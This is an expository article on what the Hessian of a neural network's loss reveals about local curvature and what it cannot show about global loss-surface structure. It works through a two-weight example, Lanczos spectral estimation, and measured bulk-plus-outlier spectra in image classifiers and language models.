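# What the Hessian of a neural network's loss reveals about the loss surface, and what it cannot establish about global structure

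## What is a loss surface, and what does its Hessian measure?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, called weights. Training changes the weights to bring the network's outputs on a set of examples close to the correct ones, and the loss measures how far off they still are. Baskerville, Granziol and Keating (2021), in *Appearance of random matrix theory in deep learning*, give the example of a network that predicts the price of a house from facts about it. The loss on each house is the squared difference between the predicted and true prices, and averaging over every house in the data gives a single number for each setting of the weights. The loss surface is this average as a function of the weights, with the data held fixed.

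Petersen and Zech (2024), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, define a loss surface for one architecture and one dataset, so new data or an extra layer gives a new surface. With two weights, the surface can be drawn as a landscape, with the weights as map coordinates and the loss as height. With ten million weights, which Baskerville and colleagues describe as not uncommon, it can't be drawn. Published pictures show two-dimensional slices. Petersen and Zech warn that a slice along random directions will very likely be at right angles to the path that training took, and so miss the most relevant features. Researchers therefore often choose one point on the surface and measure the derivatives of the loss there.

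### Slope, curvature and critical points

The gradient g is the vector of the loss's first derivatives with respect to each weight. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent, the basic training method, repeatedly moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction, replacing w with w − ηg, where η is the learning rate. The updates stop at a critical point, where the gradient is zero. A critical point is a local minimum if no nearby point has a lower loss, and a saddle if the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. A global minimum has the lowest loss anywhere on the surface.

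The gradient is zero at all of these points, so telling them apart takes second derivatives. The Hessian H is the symmetric matrix that holds them, with one row and one column per weight. It enters through the second-order Taylor expansion, which approximates the loss after a small change δ in the weights:

L(w + δ) = L(w) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ + terms of third order and higher

At a critical point the gradient term drops out, and the quadratic term governs how the loss changes nearby. Its meaning becomes plain in terms of eigenvectors. An eigenvector v of H is a direction that the matrix merely stretches, Hv = λv, and the stretching factor λ is its eigenvalue. A symmetric matrix has a full set of mutually perpendicular eigenvectors, so any change δ is a sum of steps of sizes c₁, c₂, … along them, and

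½ δᵀHδ = ½ (λ₁c₁² + λ₂c₂² + …)

Each eigenvalue is the curvature of the surface along its eigenvector. A step of 0.1 along a direction with eigenvalue 100 raises the loss by about 0.5. The same step along a direction with eigenvalue 0.01 raises it by 0.00005, which is negligible for most purposes. The surface bends downwards along directions with negative eigenvalues, and the index of a critical point is its number of negative eigenvalues. A minimum has index zero, and a critical point with both positive and negative eigenvalues is a saddle.

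The eigenvalues also control how gradient descent behaves near a critical point. Each step moves the weights towards the point along directions of positive curvature and away from it along directions of negative curvature, in proportion to the eigenvalue (Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2014, *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*). So gradient descent leaves a saddle, but it can do so very slowly if the negative eigenvalues are close to zero.

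A zero eigenvalue means only that the quadratic term is zero along that direction, and higher-order terms can still change the loss. For example, x⁴, −x⁴ and x³ all have zero slope and zero curvature at x = 0, but the first has a minimum there, the second a maximum and the third neither. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (Huang, Ostrow and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts from a trained network and moves through weight space along eigenvectors with near-zero eigenvalues, looking for different networks with the same outputs. After each step, it takes a few gradient steps to undo the drift not captured by the Hessian. When the remaining drift passes a threshold, it recomputes the flat directions, because those computed at the starting point are no longer accurate.

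### Splitting the Hessian in two

A loss surface can curve for two reasons. The loss function curves as the outputs change, and the outputs themselves depend on the weights in a curved way. The chain rule separates the two. Take squared error over m examples, and let fᵢ be the network's output on example i, yᵢ the target and eᵢ = fᵢ − yᵢ the error. The loss and its gradient are

L = (1/2m) Σ eᵢ² and ∇L = (1/m) Σ eᵢ ∇fᵢ

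Differentiating the gradient with the product rule gives

H = (1/m) Σ ∇fᵢ ∇fᵢᵀ + (1/m) Σ eᵢ ∇²fᵢ = G + R

G, the Gauss-Newton matrix, is the Hessian that would result if the network were replaced by its linear approximation in the weights. For any direction v, vᵀGv is the average of (∇fᵢ·v)², so G has no negative eigenvalues. The residual term R adds up the network's own curvature on each example, multiplied by the error on that example. R can have either sign, and any downward curvature of the loss surface comes from it.

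Classification networks usually train on cross-entropy, a loss that penalises a low predicted probability for the correct class. In *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) give the general form of the split, in which G also contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. G still has no negative eigenvalues as long as the loss is convex in the outputs, as cross-entropy and squared error are. They also note that the split depends on where one draws the line between "loss" and "network". If the whole computation counts as loss, G is the Hessian itself. The convention is to draw the line at the network's output.

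G approximates H, and the gap between them is R, which shrinks as the errors shrink. For a loss of the form ½ Σ eᵢ², *Stochastic and Noisy Oracles in Smooth Continuous Optimization*, a 2026 work on optimisation methods, shows that if no single output has curvature above some constant, the gap is at most that constant times the sum of the absolute errors.

H equals G when the network fits the data perfectly. A zero gradient does not guarantee this equality, because the products eᵢ∇fᵢ can sum to zero while the individual errors eᵢ are large, and R may then be large too.

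*Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) gives two further cases. In extremely wide networks with suitable initialisation and a small learning rate, the output stays close to a linear function of the weights throughout training, so ∇²fᵢ is close to zero whatever the errors. In networks with piecewise-linear activations such as ReLU, which passes positive inputs through and sets negative ones to zero, the output is linear in the weights of any single layer when the other layers are held fixed. R then has entries only between layers, not within them. (For such networks the Hessian exists only away from the kinks.) For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, *Rethinking Activation Functions* (2026) bounds the remaining part of R by the average of error size times input size. In its experiment, the largest eigenvalues of H and G stayed close to each other for most of training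 after the first 100 updates. *A New Perspective on Shampoo's Preconditioner* (2024) reports that earlier work also found that G closely tracks the full Hessian during training.

The small-error argument is weaker under cross-entropy. As the predicted probability p of the correct class approaches 1, the error shrinks like 1 − p, but so does the curvature of the loss with respect to the output, and with it G. R can therefore be small in absolute terms without being small relative to G, so the evidence that the Hessian and G agree there comes more from measurement than from algebra. Dauphin and colleagues warn that the two matrices can differ greatly at saddles with strong negative curvature.

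### A network with two weights

A minimal example is the network f(x) = abx, which has one hidden unit, two weights and no activation function. Training it on the single data point x = 1 with target 1 gives the loss L = (ab − 1)²/2. With error e = ab − 1, the gradient is (eb, ea), which is zero when e = 0 or both weights are zero. The critical points are therefore the origin and the valley ab = 1, a hyperbola with one branch where both weights are positive and another where both are negative.

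Differentiating again gives a Hessian with diagonal entries b² and a² and off-diagonal entry 2ab − 1. G contributes ab to the off-diagonal entry, and R, whose diagonal entries are zero, contributes ab − 1. *Can Stability be Detrimental?* (2024) gives the corresponding matrix for any loss that depends on the two weights only through their product.

| Weights (a, b) | Loss | Eigenvalues of G | Eigenvalues of H | Kind of point |
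|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 and 2 | 0 and 2 | minimum |
| (10, 0.1) | 0 | 0 and 100.01 | 0 and 100.01 | minimum |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.28 | 0 and 0.5 | −0.25 and 0.75 | not critical |
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0 and 0 | −1 and +1 | saddle, index 1 |

On the valley floor, the error and R are both zero, and the eigenvalues are 0 and a² + b². The eigenvalue a² + b² is the curvature across the valley, in the direction (b, a), and 0 is the curvature along it, in the direction (a, −b). The points (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute the same function, f(x) = x, but the curvature across the valley is about fifty times larger at the second. Gan (2026) notes in *Product-Stability* that for losses of this type, the largest eigenvalue, or sharpness, can be made arbitrarily large by moving along the valley. Sharpness limits how large a learning rate gradient descent can use stably.

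At the origin G is zero and all the curvature comes from R. The loss falls along (1, 1), towards either branch of the valley, and rises along (1, −1). Gradient descent started with a = −b converges to the saddle if the learning rate is small enough. Started from a = b = 0.001 with a learning rate of 0.1, it escapes, but the weights grow by only about a tenth at each step and need roughly 50 steps to reach 0.1, during which the loss barely changes.

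The example also shows how quickly the second-order Taylor expansion becomes inaccurate away from (1, 1). A step of length t in the flat direction raises the loss by t⁴/8, which is about 0.00001 for t = 0.1 and 2 for t = 2, while the quadratic term predicts no change. The quadratic term can also overestimate the loss. At (−1, −1), straight across the valley wall, it predicts a loss of 8, but the true loss is 0 because that point lies on the other branch.

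### Two meanings of "local"

The Hessian measures only local properties of the loss surface, meaning those at one point in weight space and its immediate surroundings. *Taxonomizing local versus global structure in neural network loss landscapes* (Yang, Hodgkinson and colleagues, 2021) accordingly classifies the largest Hessian eigenvalue as a local measure, and the ease of moving between separately trained networks as a global one.

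Baskerville and colleagues use "local" in a different sense, to describe position in the spectrum. The spectrum of a Hessian is the full list of its eigenvalues, and the spectral density is the overall histogram of that list. A statistic is local in the spectrum if it concerns neighbouring eigenvalues on the scale of the average gap between them. If a hundred eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 and only ten between 1 and 2, typical gaps are about 0.01 in the first interval and 0.1 in the second. Dividing each gap by the typical gap in its neighbourhood removes the influence of the density. Physicists call the distribution of these rescaled gaps spacing statistics, and Baskerville and colleagues compared this distribution with the predictions for random matrices.

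Two adjacent eigenvalues of the Hessian describe the curvature of the loss surface at the same setting of the weights, along perpendicular directions. A statistic of the spacings between eigenvalues is therefore local in two senses, because it compares nearby eigenvalues and describes the surface at a single point. In the literature, "local statistics of the loss surface" can mean either, which makes it easy to mistake a result about gaps between eigenvalues for one about valleys in the loss surface.

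Global structure means the number of minima and saddles on the surface, their losses, and how the low-loss regions connect. Petersen and Zech make connection precise by considering the set of all weights whose loss is at most h. If this set has separate pieces, every continuous path from one piece to another must pass through points with loss above h. A piece that contains no global minimum is a spurious valley. In the two-weight network, the set has two pieces for every h below ½, one around each branch, because any path between the branches must cross a point where a = 0, and the loss there is ½. Each piece contains global minima, so neither is a spurious valley.

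The Hessian at a minimum does not show whether a low-loss path connects it to another minimum. Consider two ways of adding weights c and d to the network f(x) = abx. One adds a second hidden unit, giving f(x) = (ab + cd)x, and the other adds weights that have no effect on the output. At a = b = 1 and c = d = 0, both enlarged networks have zero loss and the same 4 × 4 Hessian, with eigenvalues 2, 0, 0 and 0. In the network with the second unit, setting a = b = cos θ and c = d = sin θ keeps ab + cd equal to 1 for every θ, so varying θ from 0 to π traces a zero-loss path from (1, 1, 0, 0) to (−1, −1, 0, 0). In the other network, every path between these points still crosses a barrier of ½. Researchers call a low-loss path between separately trained solutions mode connectivity, and finding one takes more than the curvature at its ends.

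### Why curvature looked like an explanation

Baskerville and colleagues trace the interest in loss surfaces to the observation that training runs from different random starting weights do not appear to end in poor minima, although the surface is far from convex. Gradient descent uses only the slope at its current position, so on a surface with many poor minima it would be expected to get stuck in one of them, with the outcome depending on the starting weights.

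A critical point can be a minimum only if none of its Hessian's eigenvalues is negative. If each eigenvalue were independently as likely to be negative as positive, a critical point in a network with 100 weights would have less than a one in 10³⁰ chance of being a minimum. Eigenvalues are not independent, but Dauphin and colleagues drew on a similar result from statistical physics. For random Gaussian functions of very many variables, critical points far above the global minimum are overwhelmingly saddles, the share of negative eigenvalues rises with the function's value, and the minima have values close to the global minimum. They then searched for critical points of small networks trained on reduced versions of the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10, and found that the share of negative eigenvalues also rose with the error.

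The split of the Hessian suggests the same conclusion. Petersen and Zech keep the weights and inputs fixed and consider targets that multiply every error by a factor k. The gradient is multiplied by the same factor, so a critical point stays critical, while the Hessian becomes G + kR. If R has a negative eigenvalue, so does the Hessian for large enough k, and the point cannot be a minimum. For small k, any negative eigenvalue must be close to zero. This argument compares different targets at one setting of the weights. Comparing different points on one surface, as the physics result does, requires a probability distribution over the weights, which is a further assumption.

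If the pattern held for practical networks, gradient descent would encounter few bad minima, and saddles would slow it but not trap it permanently. The pattern also suggested a new use for the Hessian. Nobody can list the critical points of a surface in ten million dimensions, but researchers can estimate eigenvalues at a single point, and could use them to check whether a real network resembles the random functions whose global structure theorists had already worked out. Huang and Deng (2026) caution in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* that the assumptions behind the analogy, such as independence between the variables, remain unverified for practical architectures.

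## What do the Hessian spectra of real networks look like?

Comparing a real network with random functions requires the eigenvalues of its Hessian, but nobody can compute all of them for a network of practical size. With P weights, the Hessian has P² entries, and a full eigendecomposition takes on the order of P³ operations. For ten million weights, that is about 400 terabytes of storage and 10²¹ operations for a single setting of the weights. Researchers instead multiply the Hessian by a modest number of vectors and infer the shape of the spectrum from the results.

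### Estimating a spectrum without the matrix

The product Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move along v, and computing it does not require H itself. The usual method computes the gradient g, then differentiates the number gᵀv with respect to the weights. Since v is constant, the result is Hv. This takes about as much computation as a few gradients.

The Lanczos algorithm, which Cornelius Lanczos published in 1950, turns such products into approximate eigenvalues:

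1. Pick a random direction q₁ of length one.
2. Compute Hq₁ and record α₁ = q₁ᵀHq₁, the curvature along q₁. Subtract α₁q₁ from Hq₁, record the length of the remainder as β₁, and rescale the remainder to length one. The result, q₂, is perpendicular to q₁.
3. Compute Hq₂, record α₂, subtract the parts along q₂ and q₁, and carry on in the same way for m steps.

The recorded numbers form a small m × m matrix, with the α's on the diagonal and the β's on the diagonals next to it. Its eigenvalues, called Ritz values, approximate eigenvalues of H. Each Ritz value has a weight, the square of the first entry of the matching eigenvector of the small matrix, and the weights add up to one.

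Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, suggest thinking of each Ritz value as representing a group of eigenvalues. Its weight is then the share of q₁ that lies along that group's eigenvectors. A random q₁ lies about equally along all P eigenvectors, so multiplying the weight by P estimates how many eigenvalues the group contains. They call this interpretation imprecise but useful. The exact guarantee is that the weighted Ritz values have the same mean, mean square and so on, up to the power 2m − 1, as the true eigenvalues weighted by their shares of q₁. The whole method is Lanczos quadrature, often called stochastic because it starts from random vectors.

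Suppose a network has 1,000 parameters, and its Hessian has 990 eigenvalues equal to 0 and ten equal to 5. Two Lanczos steps from a random starting vector return the Ritz values 0 and 5, with weights near 0.99 and 0.01. Multiplying the second weight by 1,000 gives an estimate of about ten eigenvalues at 5. If those ten were instead spread between 4.9 and 5.1, two steps would still return only one value near 5. The estimated count also depends on how much of the starting vector lies along those ten eigenvectors, and with one starting vector it would typically be off by four or five. For a group of 100,000 eigenvalues, the typical error is under half a percent, so a single starting vector can accurately describe the parts of a spectrum where many eigenvalues cluster.

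The Lanczos method also estimates the two ends of the spectrum well. *Beyond Random Matrix Theory for Deep Networks* (Granziol, 2020) gives the standard bounds. The largest Ritz value never exceeds the largest eigenvalue, the smallest never falls below the smallest eigenvalue, and both errors shrink as the number of steps grows. A Lanczos estimate of sharpness is therefore slightly low, if anything.

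Researchers can measure the gaps between neighbouring eigenvalues only on matrices small enough to decompose in full, because this requires every eigenvalue in some stretch of the spectrum. Meterez and colleagues obtained 1,200 Ritz values for each matrix of 168 million eigenvalues. Each Ritz value therefore represents 140,000 eigenvalues on average, which is too coarse to show the gaps between them.

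### Where the estimates go wrong

In exact arithmetic, each new Lanczos direction is perpendicular to all the earlier ones. On a computer, rounding errors accumulate and the algorithm drifts back towards directions it has already covered. It then returns the same extreme eigenvalue more than once, and the extra copies are called ghosts. In *HessFormer*, Granziol (2025) ran 25 steps on a language model with 1.5 billion weights, with and without a correction for this. The uncorrected run preserved the range of the spectrum and the shape of its bulk, but it already contained several ghosts. He recommends fewer than 20 steps for uncorrected runs.

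The correction, reorthogonalisation, subtracts from each new vector its components along all the previous ones, which requires keeping them all in memory. Meterez and colleagues found that the uncorrected algorithm quickly lost accuracy at around 100 steps, whatever the numerical precision. They stored every vector, which took about 750 gigabytes per checkpoint, spread over 16 GPUs.

A second error comes from the products themselves. Software that splits a very large model across many GPUs often discards the information needed to differentiate twice. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, get round this by computing the gradient at two nearby points:

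Hv ≈ [∇L(w + εv) − ∇L(w − εv)] / 2ε

If ε is too large, the formula averages the curvature over a stretch of the surface where it changes, and if ε is too small, the two gradients are so similar that subtracting them leaves mostly rounding error. The first error grows like ε² and the second like 1/ε, so the best value lies in between. For 32-bit arithmetic, Granziol and Juarev calculate that it should be between 0.001 and 0.01.

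In their experiments, the best step size was lower. On Pythia-160M, a small open language model, isolated large eigenvalues were clear for step sizes ε between 0.0001 and 0.001. At 0.00001 and at 0.01, the spectrum resembled that of a random matrix, with no clear outliers. A badly chosen step size can therefore make a trained network look like the random matrix that theorists want to compare it with.

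The number of steps limits how small an eigenvalue the method can resolve. As a rule of thumb, Meterez and colleagues put the limit for m steps at about 1/m² of the largest eigenvalue. Adding random starts does not lower this limit. *WinQ* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of language models trained with coarsely rounded weights, used 200 starts of 100 steps each. That took 20,000 Hessian-vector products, compared with 1,200 for a single 1,200-step run, which can resolve much smaller eigenvalues.

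| Source | Network | Lanczos steps | Smallest resolvable eigenvalue, relative to the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meterez and colleagues | language model, 168 million weights | 1,200 | about 1/1,440,000 |
| Li and colleagues | language model, about 1 billion weights | 100 | about 1/10,000 |
| Granziol, *HessFormer* | language model, 70 billion weights | 10 | about 1/100 |
| Granziol and Juarev | language model, 120 billion weights | 10 | about 1/100 |

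The rule is somewhat optimistic for the full Hessian, which has large eigenvalues of both signs. The algorithm must resolve both ends before it reaches the values near zero, and this roughly halves the effective depth. The deep runs have the best support. Meterez and colleagues tested their method on artificial spectra with known eigenvalues and recovered them closely, even far into the tail. They also computed a spectrum once from 10 million tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads) and once from 100 million, and found no significant difference.

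### A bulk and a few outliers

Meterez and colleagues recount the early measurements of Hessian spectra. In 2016 and 2017, Levent Sagun and colleagues studied networks small enough for exact calculation. In 2018 and 2019, Vardan Papyan, and separately Behrooz Ghorbani with two colleagues, used Lanczos quadrature to estimate the spectra of larger image classifiers. Several of these studies reported that nearly all eigenvalues of a trained classifier's Hessian lie in a bulk close to zero, while a few outliers, roughly as many as there are classes, lie well above it. A network that sorts images into ten categories would have about ten outliers, even if it has many millions of weights.

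The loss surface around a trained classifier is nearly flat in most directions and steep in a few. The number of steep directions matters because it links the spectrum to the task rather than to the size of the network.

### Two classical densities that do not fit

Random matrix theory, the study of matrices with random entries, provides two standard eigenvalue densities to compare with Hessian spectra. If a large symmetric matrix has independent entries with mean zero and equal variance, the histogram of its eigenvalues has the shape of a semicircle centred on zero, with a sharp cutoff at both edges. The usual example is the Gaussian Orthogonal Ensemble (GOE), in which the entries are Gaussian. Some theories of loss surfaces use it as a model of the Hessian.

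The other is the Marchenko-Pastur density, which some theories use for the Gauss-Newton matrix G. If the entries of the N per-example gradients that make up G were independent noise with variance σ², the spectrum of G would depend only on σ² and the ratio q = P/N. With more weights than examples, a fraction 1 − 1/q of the eigenvalues would be zero, and the rest would lie between σ²(1 − √q)² and σ²(1 + √q)². For σ = 1 and q = 4, three quarters would be zero and the rest would lie between 1 and 9, leaving a gap between 0 and 1.

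In 2020, Granziol compared both densities with the Hessian spectra of two image classifiers, VGG-16 and PreResNet-110, at the end of training on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes of small images. The spectra had a tall peak at zero, a lopsided bulk, and outliers, some of them negative, so they did not look like semicircles. For VGG-16, Granziol also measured G and the residual term R separately. The eigenvalues of G crowded around zero without a gap and thinned out rapidly, whereas the Marchenko-Pastur density would put most of the non-zero ones some distance from zero. R, which some theories model with a semicircle, also had a sharp peak at zero, along with outliers smaller than those of G.

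Network size cannot explain the mismatch. The spectra of such random matrices are known to approach their limiting densities with an error that shrinks like P^(−1/4), which is under 0.02 for the 15 million weights of VGG-16. Granziol found better visual matches among random matrices with more structure, such as products of several random matrices, or sparse matrices, in which most entries are zero. The sparse matrices fit only partially, since about 84% of the Hessian entries he sampled from VGG-16 were smaller than a millionth but only about 8% were below hardware precision.

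Several theories of the whole loss surface assume one of the two classical densities, so the mismatch affects them directly. The gaps between neighbouring eigenvalues could still follow random-matrix predictions, because spacing statistics divide out the density.

### A closer look at the bulk

The two-part picture describes the bulk only as a single lump near zero. Tang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Overlooked Hessian Structure*, report that the spectra of well-trained networks, from image networks to large language models, follow a power law. If the eigenvalues are sorted from largest to smallest, the i-th is proportional to i^(−α) for some exponent α, which gives a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes. Unlike the semicircle, a power law has no sharp edge where the bulk stops.

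*On the Power-Law Hessian Spectrums in Deep Learning* (2022), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, applied goodness-of-fit tests to about the top 1,000 eigenvalues of trained networks and found a power law with an exponent near 1. Passing such a test means that it detected no departure from a power law, but data following another steeply falling curve might also pass. The tests also covered only the top edge of a spectrum with millions of eigenvalues.

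Meterez and colleagues measured much further down the spectrum. They trained a language model with 150 million weights, or 168 million including the layers that convert tokens to and from vectors, on 3 billion tokens of web text. They did separate runs with batches of 1, 64 and 1,024 sequences per update, and took measurements 10%, 50% and 100% of the way through training.

At each point, Meterez and colleagues estimated the spectra of the Hessian H and of G, both before and after the rescaling that their optimiser, Adam, applies. Adam divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the typical size of that weight's gradient. The effect resembles gradient descent on a surface whose axes have been stretched or shrunk. The relevant curvature is then D⁻¹H, where D is the diagonal matrix of those estimates. They call this the preconditioned Hessian.

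With batches of 1 and 64, the spectra split at a rank of about 8,192, the size of the model's vocabulary. The eigenvectors of the larger eigenvalues lay mostly in the unembedding layer, the last layer, which scores each possible next token. This matches the older finding of about one outlier per class, because predicting the next token is a classification problem with one class per token. With batches of 1,024 the pattern disappeared, which Meterez and colleagues attribute to Adam's rescaling.

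In the tail, below the head, the eigenvalues followed a power law with an exponent of about 0.96 for G and about 0.65 for H, so a tenfold increase in rank makes an eigenvalue about nine times smaller for G and about four and a half times smaller for H. The fitted exponent did not depend on the batch size or on whether Adam's rescaling was included. For G, the curves matched between ranks 100,000 and 10 million after being multiplied by a constant factor. The corresponding eigenvectors were spread across layer types roughly in proportion to the number of weights in each type.

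Meterez and colleagues call this tail universal, but their evidence covers one architecture, one model size and one optimiser, as they acknowledge, and the ranks in question make up the top 6% of the spectrum. The difference between 0.96 and 0.65 also limits how far G can stand in for H. The two unscaled matrices agreed in the head at every batch size, but in the tail they agreed best at the largest batch size.

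H had negative eigenvalues, as expected for a network that does not fit its data perfectly. After Adam's rescaling, they were as large in magnitude as the positive ones with batches of 64, and much larger with batches of 1,024. Their eigenvectors lay almost entirely in the first half of each block's feed-forward network. Meterez and colleagues suspect the cause is neurons that almost never activate. Such a neuron's gradients are close to zero, so Adam's estimate of their size becomes tiny, and dividing by it inflates the curvature. For example, a curvature of −0.001 divided by an estimate of 0.000001 becomes −1,000.

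Rescaling the axes changes the size of the negative eigenvalues but not their number, because it can't turn upward curvature into downward curvature. The large negative values therefore reflect the curvature in Adam's rescaled coordinates, and are a poor guide to how sharply the original surface curves downward.

Starting the probe from the gradient instead of a random vector showed how the remaining loss, the gap between the current loss and the minimum, is distributed over the spectrum. On a quadratic surface with positive curvature, the remaining loss is the sum of (g·uᵢ)²/2λᵢ over all the eigenvectors uᵢ. Meterez and colleagues found that, in the part of the tail they could resolve, these terms fall off very slowly with rank i, like i^(−0.1) to i^(−0.2) for G. If that decay held across the whole spectrum, the largest 1% of eigenvalues would account for only about 2% of the remaining loss,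 and most of it would lie in nearly flat directions that each contribute little.

### Ten steps at 120 billion weights

The largest network with a published spectral estimate is OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion weights. Granziol and Juarev ran ten Lanczos steps on it, without reorthogonalisation, using 64-token pieces of encyclopedia text. They found extremely large negative eigenvalues and took them as a sign that the model had not memorised the text, since directions of steep descent remained. They call their plot of the spectrum only indicative, because they do not know what data the model was trained on.

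Ghosts are less of a problem in a Lanczos run of only ten steps than in a longer one, and the extreme Ritz values are bounds. Apart from numerical error, a large negative Ritz value shows that the Hessian has an eigenvalue at least that negative. The run also shows that nearly all eigenvalues are very small compared with the extremes, but not how these small eigenvalues are distributed. Ten Ritz values are too few to trace a power law, and any eigenvalue below about a hundredth of the largest merges into the peak near zero.

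*HessFormer* (2025) estimates the Hessian spectrum of a 70-billion-parameter model using ten Lanczos steps. On one dataset, the two most negative Ritz values were about −82,200 and −81,400. Multiplying their weights by 70 billion gives counts of about 1.6 and 0.9, which could be two or three separate eigenvalues, or a single one and its ghost (a spurious copy). The main peak was near zero, at about 0.01 in one run and 0.000001 in another, and Granziol could not say whether the second was exactly zero. Ten steps therefore do not show whether a network has exactly flat directions or only very gently curved ones.

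The negative eigenvalues also depend on the text used to compute the loss, because a network at a minimum for its training text need not be near one for another text. Granziol tested this with Pythia-12B, whose training data is public. The negative eigenvalues disappeared as he sampled more of that data, but large ones remained on a second dataset, which he describes as outside the training data. The 120-billion-weight model's large negative eigenvalues could also come from measuring the loss on text it wasn't trained on, so they are weak evidence that its training stopped at a saddle.

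Granziol and Juarev also report that the spectrum of Pythia-1.4B was more consistent across step sizes than that of Pythia-160M, and conclude that measures of "global" curvature become more stable with scale. The comparison involves only two models, and "global" here refers to the whole spectrum at one point in weight space, not to the global structure of the loss surface.

### What recurs and what varies

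Every trained network described here, image classifier or language model, has a tall concentration of eigenvalues near zero at every probe depth. Outliers are nearly as common, and their number follows the number of classes in image classifiers and the vocabulary size in the model of Meterez and colleagues, except at the largest batch size. Two separate groups report power-law decay, with exponents near 1 in *On the Power-Law Hessian Spectrums in Deep Learning* and, for G, in the 2026 measurements. The exponent is less stable than the general shape, since it is 0.65 for the full Hessian, and the two fits cover different stretches of the spectrum.

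These features develop during training. *On the Power-Law Hessian Spectrums in Deep Learning* reports that the power law fails the goodness-of-fit test in randomly initialised networks. In the runs of Meterez and colleagues, the spectra changed little between the halfway point and the end of training. Training with rounded weights is an exception. When Li and colleagues trained a version of Llama-3-1B with 3-bit weights, the share of eigenvalues between −0.001 and 0.001 grew from 7% at the start to 41% after 80,000 steps. After the same number of steps, the share was 55% with 2-bit weights and 63% with 1-bit weights.

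Architecture matters most for the sign of the eigenvalues. Li and colleagues found a balanced mix of positive and negative eigenvalues in the transformer layers of the full-precision model, but almost no negative ones in its embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors, so a spectrum of the whole network combines parts that behave differently.

The spectrum's shape also depends on the data. When Granziol fed random tokens to a trained language model, the peak near zero remained but the outliers vanished. With news text, the spectrum decayed roughly like a power law and had outliers. The number of outliers grew with the sample size, whereas in earlier image classifiers it had hardly changed. The outliers therefore depend on both the network and the data.

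The effect of the loss function is the least explored. Almost all the classifiers and language models above were trained with cross-entropy, so it is largely untested in these measurements whether the bulk, the outliers and the power-law tail would all persist under squared error. *Towards Quantifying the Hessian Structure of Neural Networks* (2025) cites an earlier finding that another pattern, the clustering of the Hessian's largest entries in blocks along its diagonal, disappears under squared error. But a matrix can lose its block structure without changing its eigenvalues, so this finding doesn't show whether the spectrum would change too.

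## Why do different networks share a bulk and a few outliers?

The bulk and the outliers need separate explanations, because a theory can account for the number of steep directions without explaining why all the others are nearly flat. The cause also determines which networks should show the pattern. If outliers come from the classes in the data, a network trained on a task without classes may not have any. Researchers have looked for causes in the number of examples, the classes, the input data, the depth of the network and the symmetries of the problem, and some of these turn out to be the same mechanism described in different terms.

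### More weights than examples

Levent Sagun and colleagues explained part of the bulk in their early measurements by comparing the number of training examples with the number of weights. For a network with one output, each example adds a multiple of ∇fᵢ∇fᵢᵀ to the Gauss-Newton matrix G, and this term has curvature only along ∇fᵢ. With N examples, G therefore has at most N nonzero eigenvalues, so in a network with P weights at least P − N eigenvalues are zero. With ten million weights and 50,000 examples, at least 99.5% of the eigenvalues are zero.

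Once examples outnumber weights, P − N is negative, so every matrix satisfies the bound. Arjevani (2026) points out in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* that the bulk persists in this regime, and also when the loss is averaged over the whole data distribution instead of a finite sample. The bound is even weaker for networks with several outputs, because each example can add curvature in as many directions as there are outputs. One of the estimates by Meterez and colleagues uses 10 million tokens, with 8,192 possible next tokens. Those could add curvature in about 80 billion directions, far more than the model's 168 million weights, but its spectrum still peaks near zero.

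### Gradients that cluster by class

Fort and Ganguli (2019), in *Emergent properties of the local geometry of neural loss landscapes*, started from an observation about logits, the scores (one per class) that a classifier converts into probabilities. They compared the gradients of these scores across examples, in fully connected and convolutional networks. Gradients of the same logit pointed in similar directions whatever the example, while gradients of different logits were nearly perpendicular. The gradient of logit k on any example is therefore a mean vector c_k plus a remainder specific to that example. If the remainders are independent noise and the residual term R is negligible, then

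G ≈ Σ c_k M_kl c_lᵀ + noise

The sum runs over all pairs of classes k and l. M_kl is the average over examples of p_k(δ_kl − p_l), where p_k is the predicted probability of class k, and δ_kl is 1 if k = l and 0 otherwise. With C classes, the sum has curvature along at most C directions, and this maximum falls to C − 1 because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. These C − 1 directions give the outliers, and the noise gives the bulk.

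Fort and Ganguli tested the idea by drawing all these quantities at random in a simulation with 1,000 weights, 300 examples and ten classes. The resulting matrix had a bulk and nine outliers. Stronger noise would widen the bulk until it absorbed the outliers. Measurements support the model's assumption that gradients cluster, but the model does not explain why they do.

Papyan (2020), in *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra*, replaced the random noise with a finer decomposition of real gradients. For each example, Papyan considered the gradient that would result from each possible label, including the wrong ones. G is the average of the outer products of these gradients, weighted by the probability that the network assigns to each label. Grouping them by true class and hypothetical label splits G into four parts:

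| Part of G | Eigenvalues it produces | With ten classes |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over all the gradients | the largest outlier | 1 |
| Means for each true class | C − 1 further outliers | 9 |
| Means for each pair of true class and label | C(C − 1) smaller outliers, which may merge into a "mini-bulk" | 90 |
| Spread within each pair | the main bulk | the rest |

The means produce outliers because G averages the products vvᵀ without subtracting the mean of v, as Papyan showed in *Measurements of Three-Level Hierarchical Structure in the Outliers in the Spectrum* (2019). If every gradient v were the same vector plus a little scatter, G would have one eigenvalue near the squared length of that vector and many small ones from the scatter. A covariance matrix, which subtracts the mean, would have only the small ones.

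Papyan checked each attribution by subtracting one part from the matrix and recomputing the spectrum, and the matching feature disappeared. This is stronger evidence than a matching count because it ties particular outliers to particular averages. In the 2019 measurements, the approximation also deviated somewhat from the true outliers, and the clusters changed during training, with the means grouping first by hypothetical label and only later by true class.

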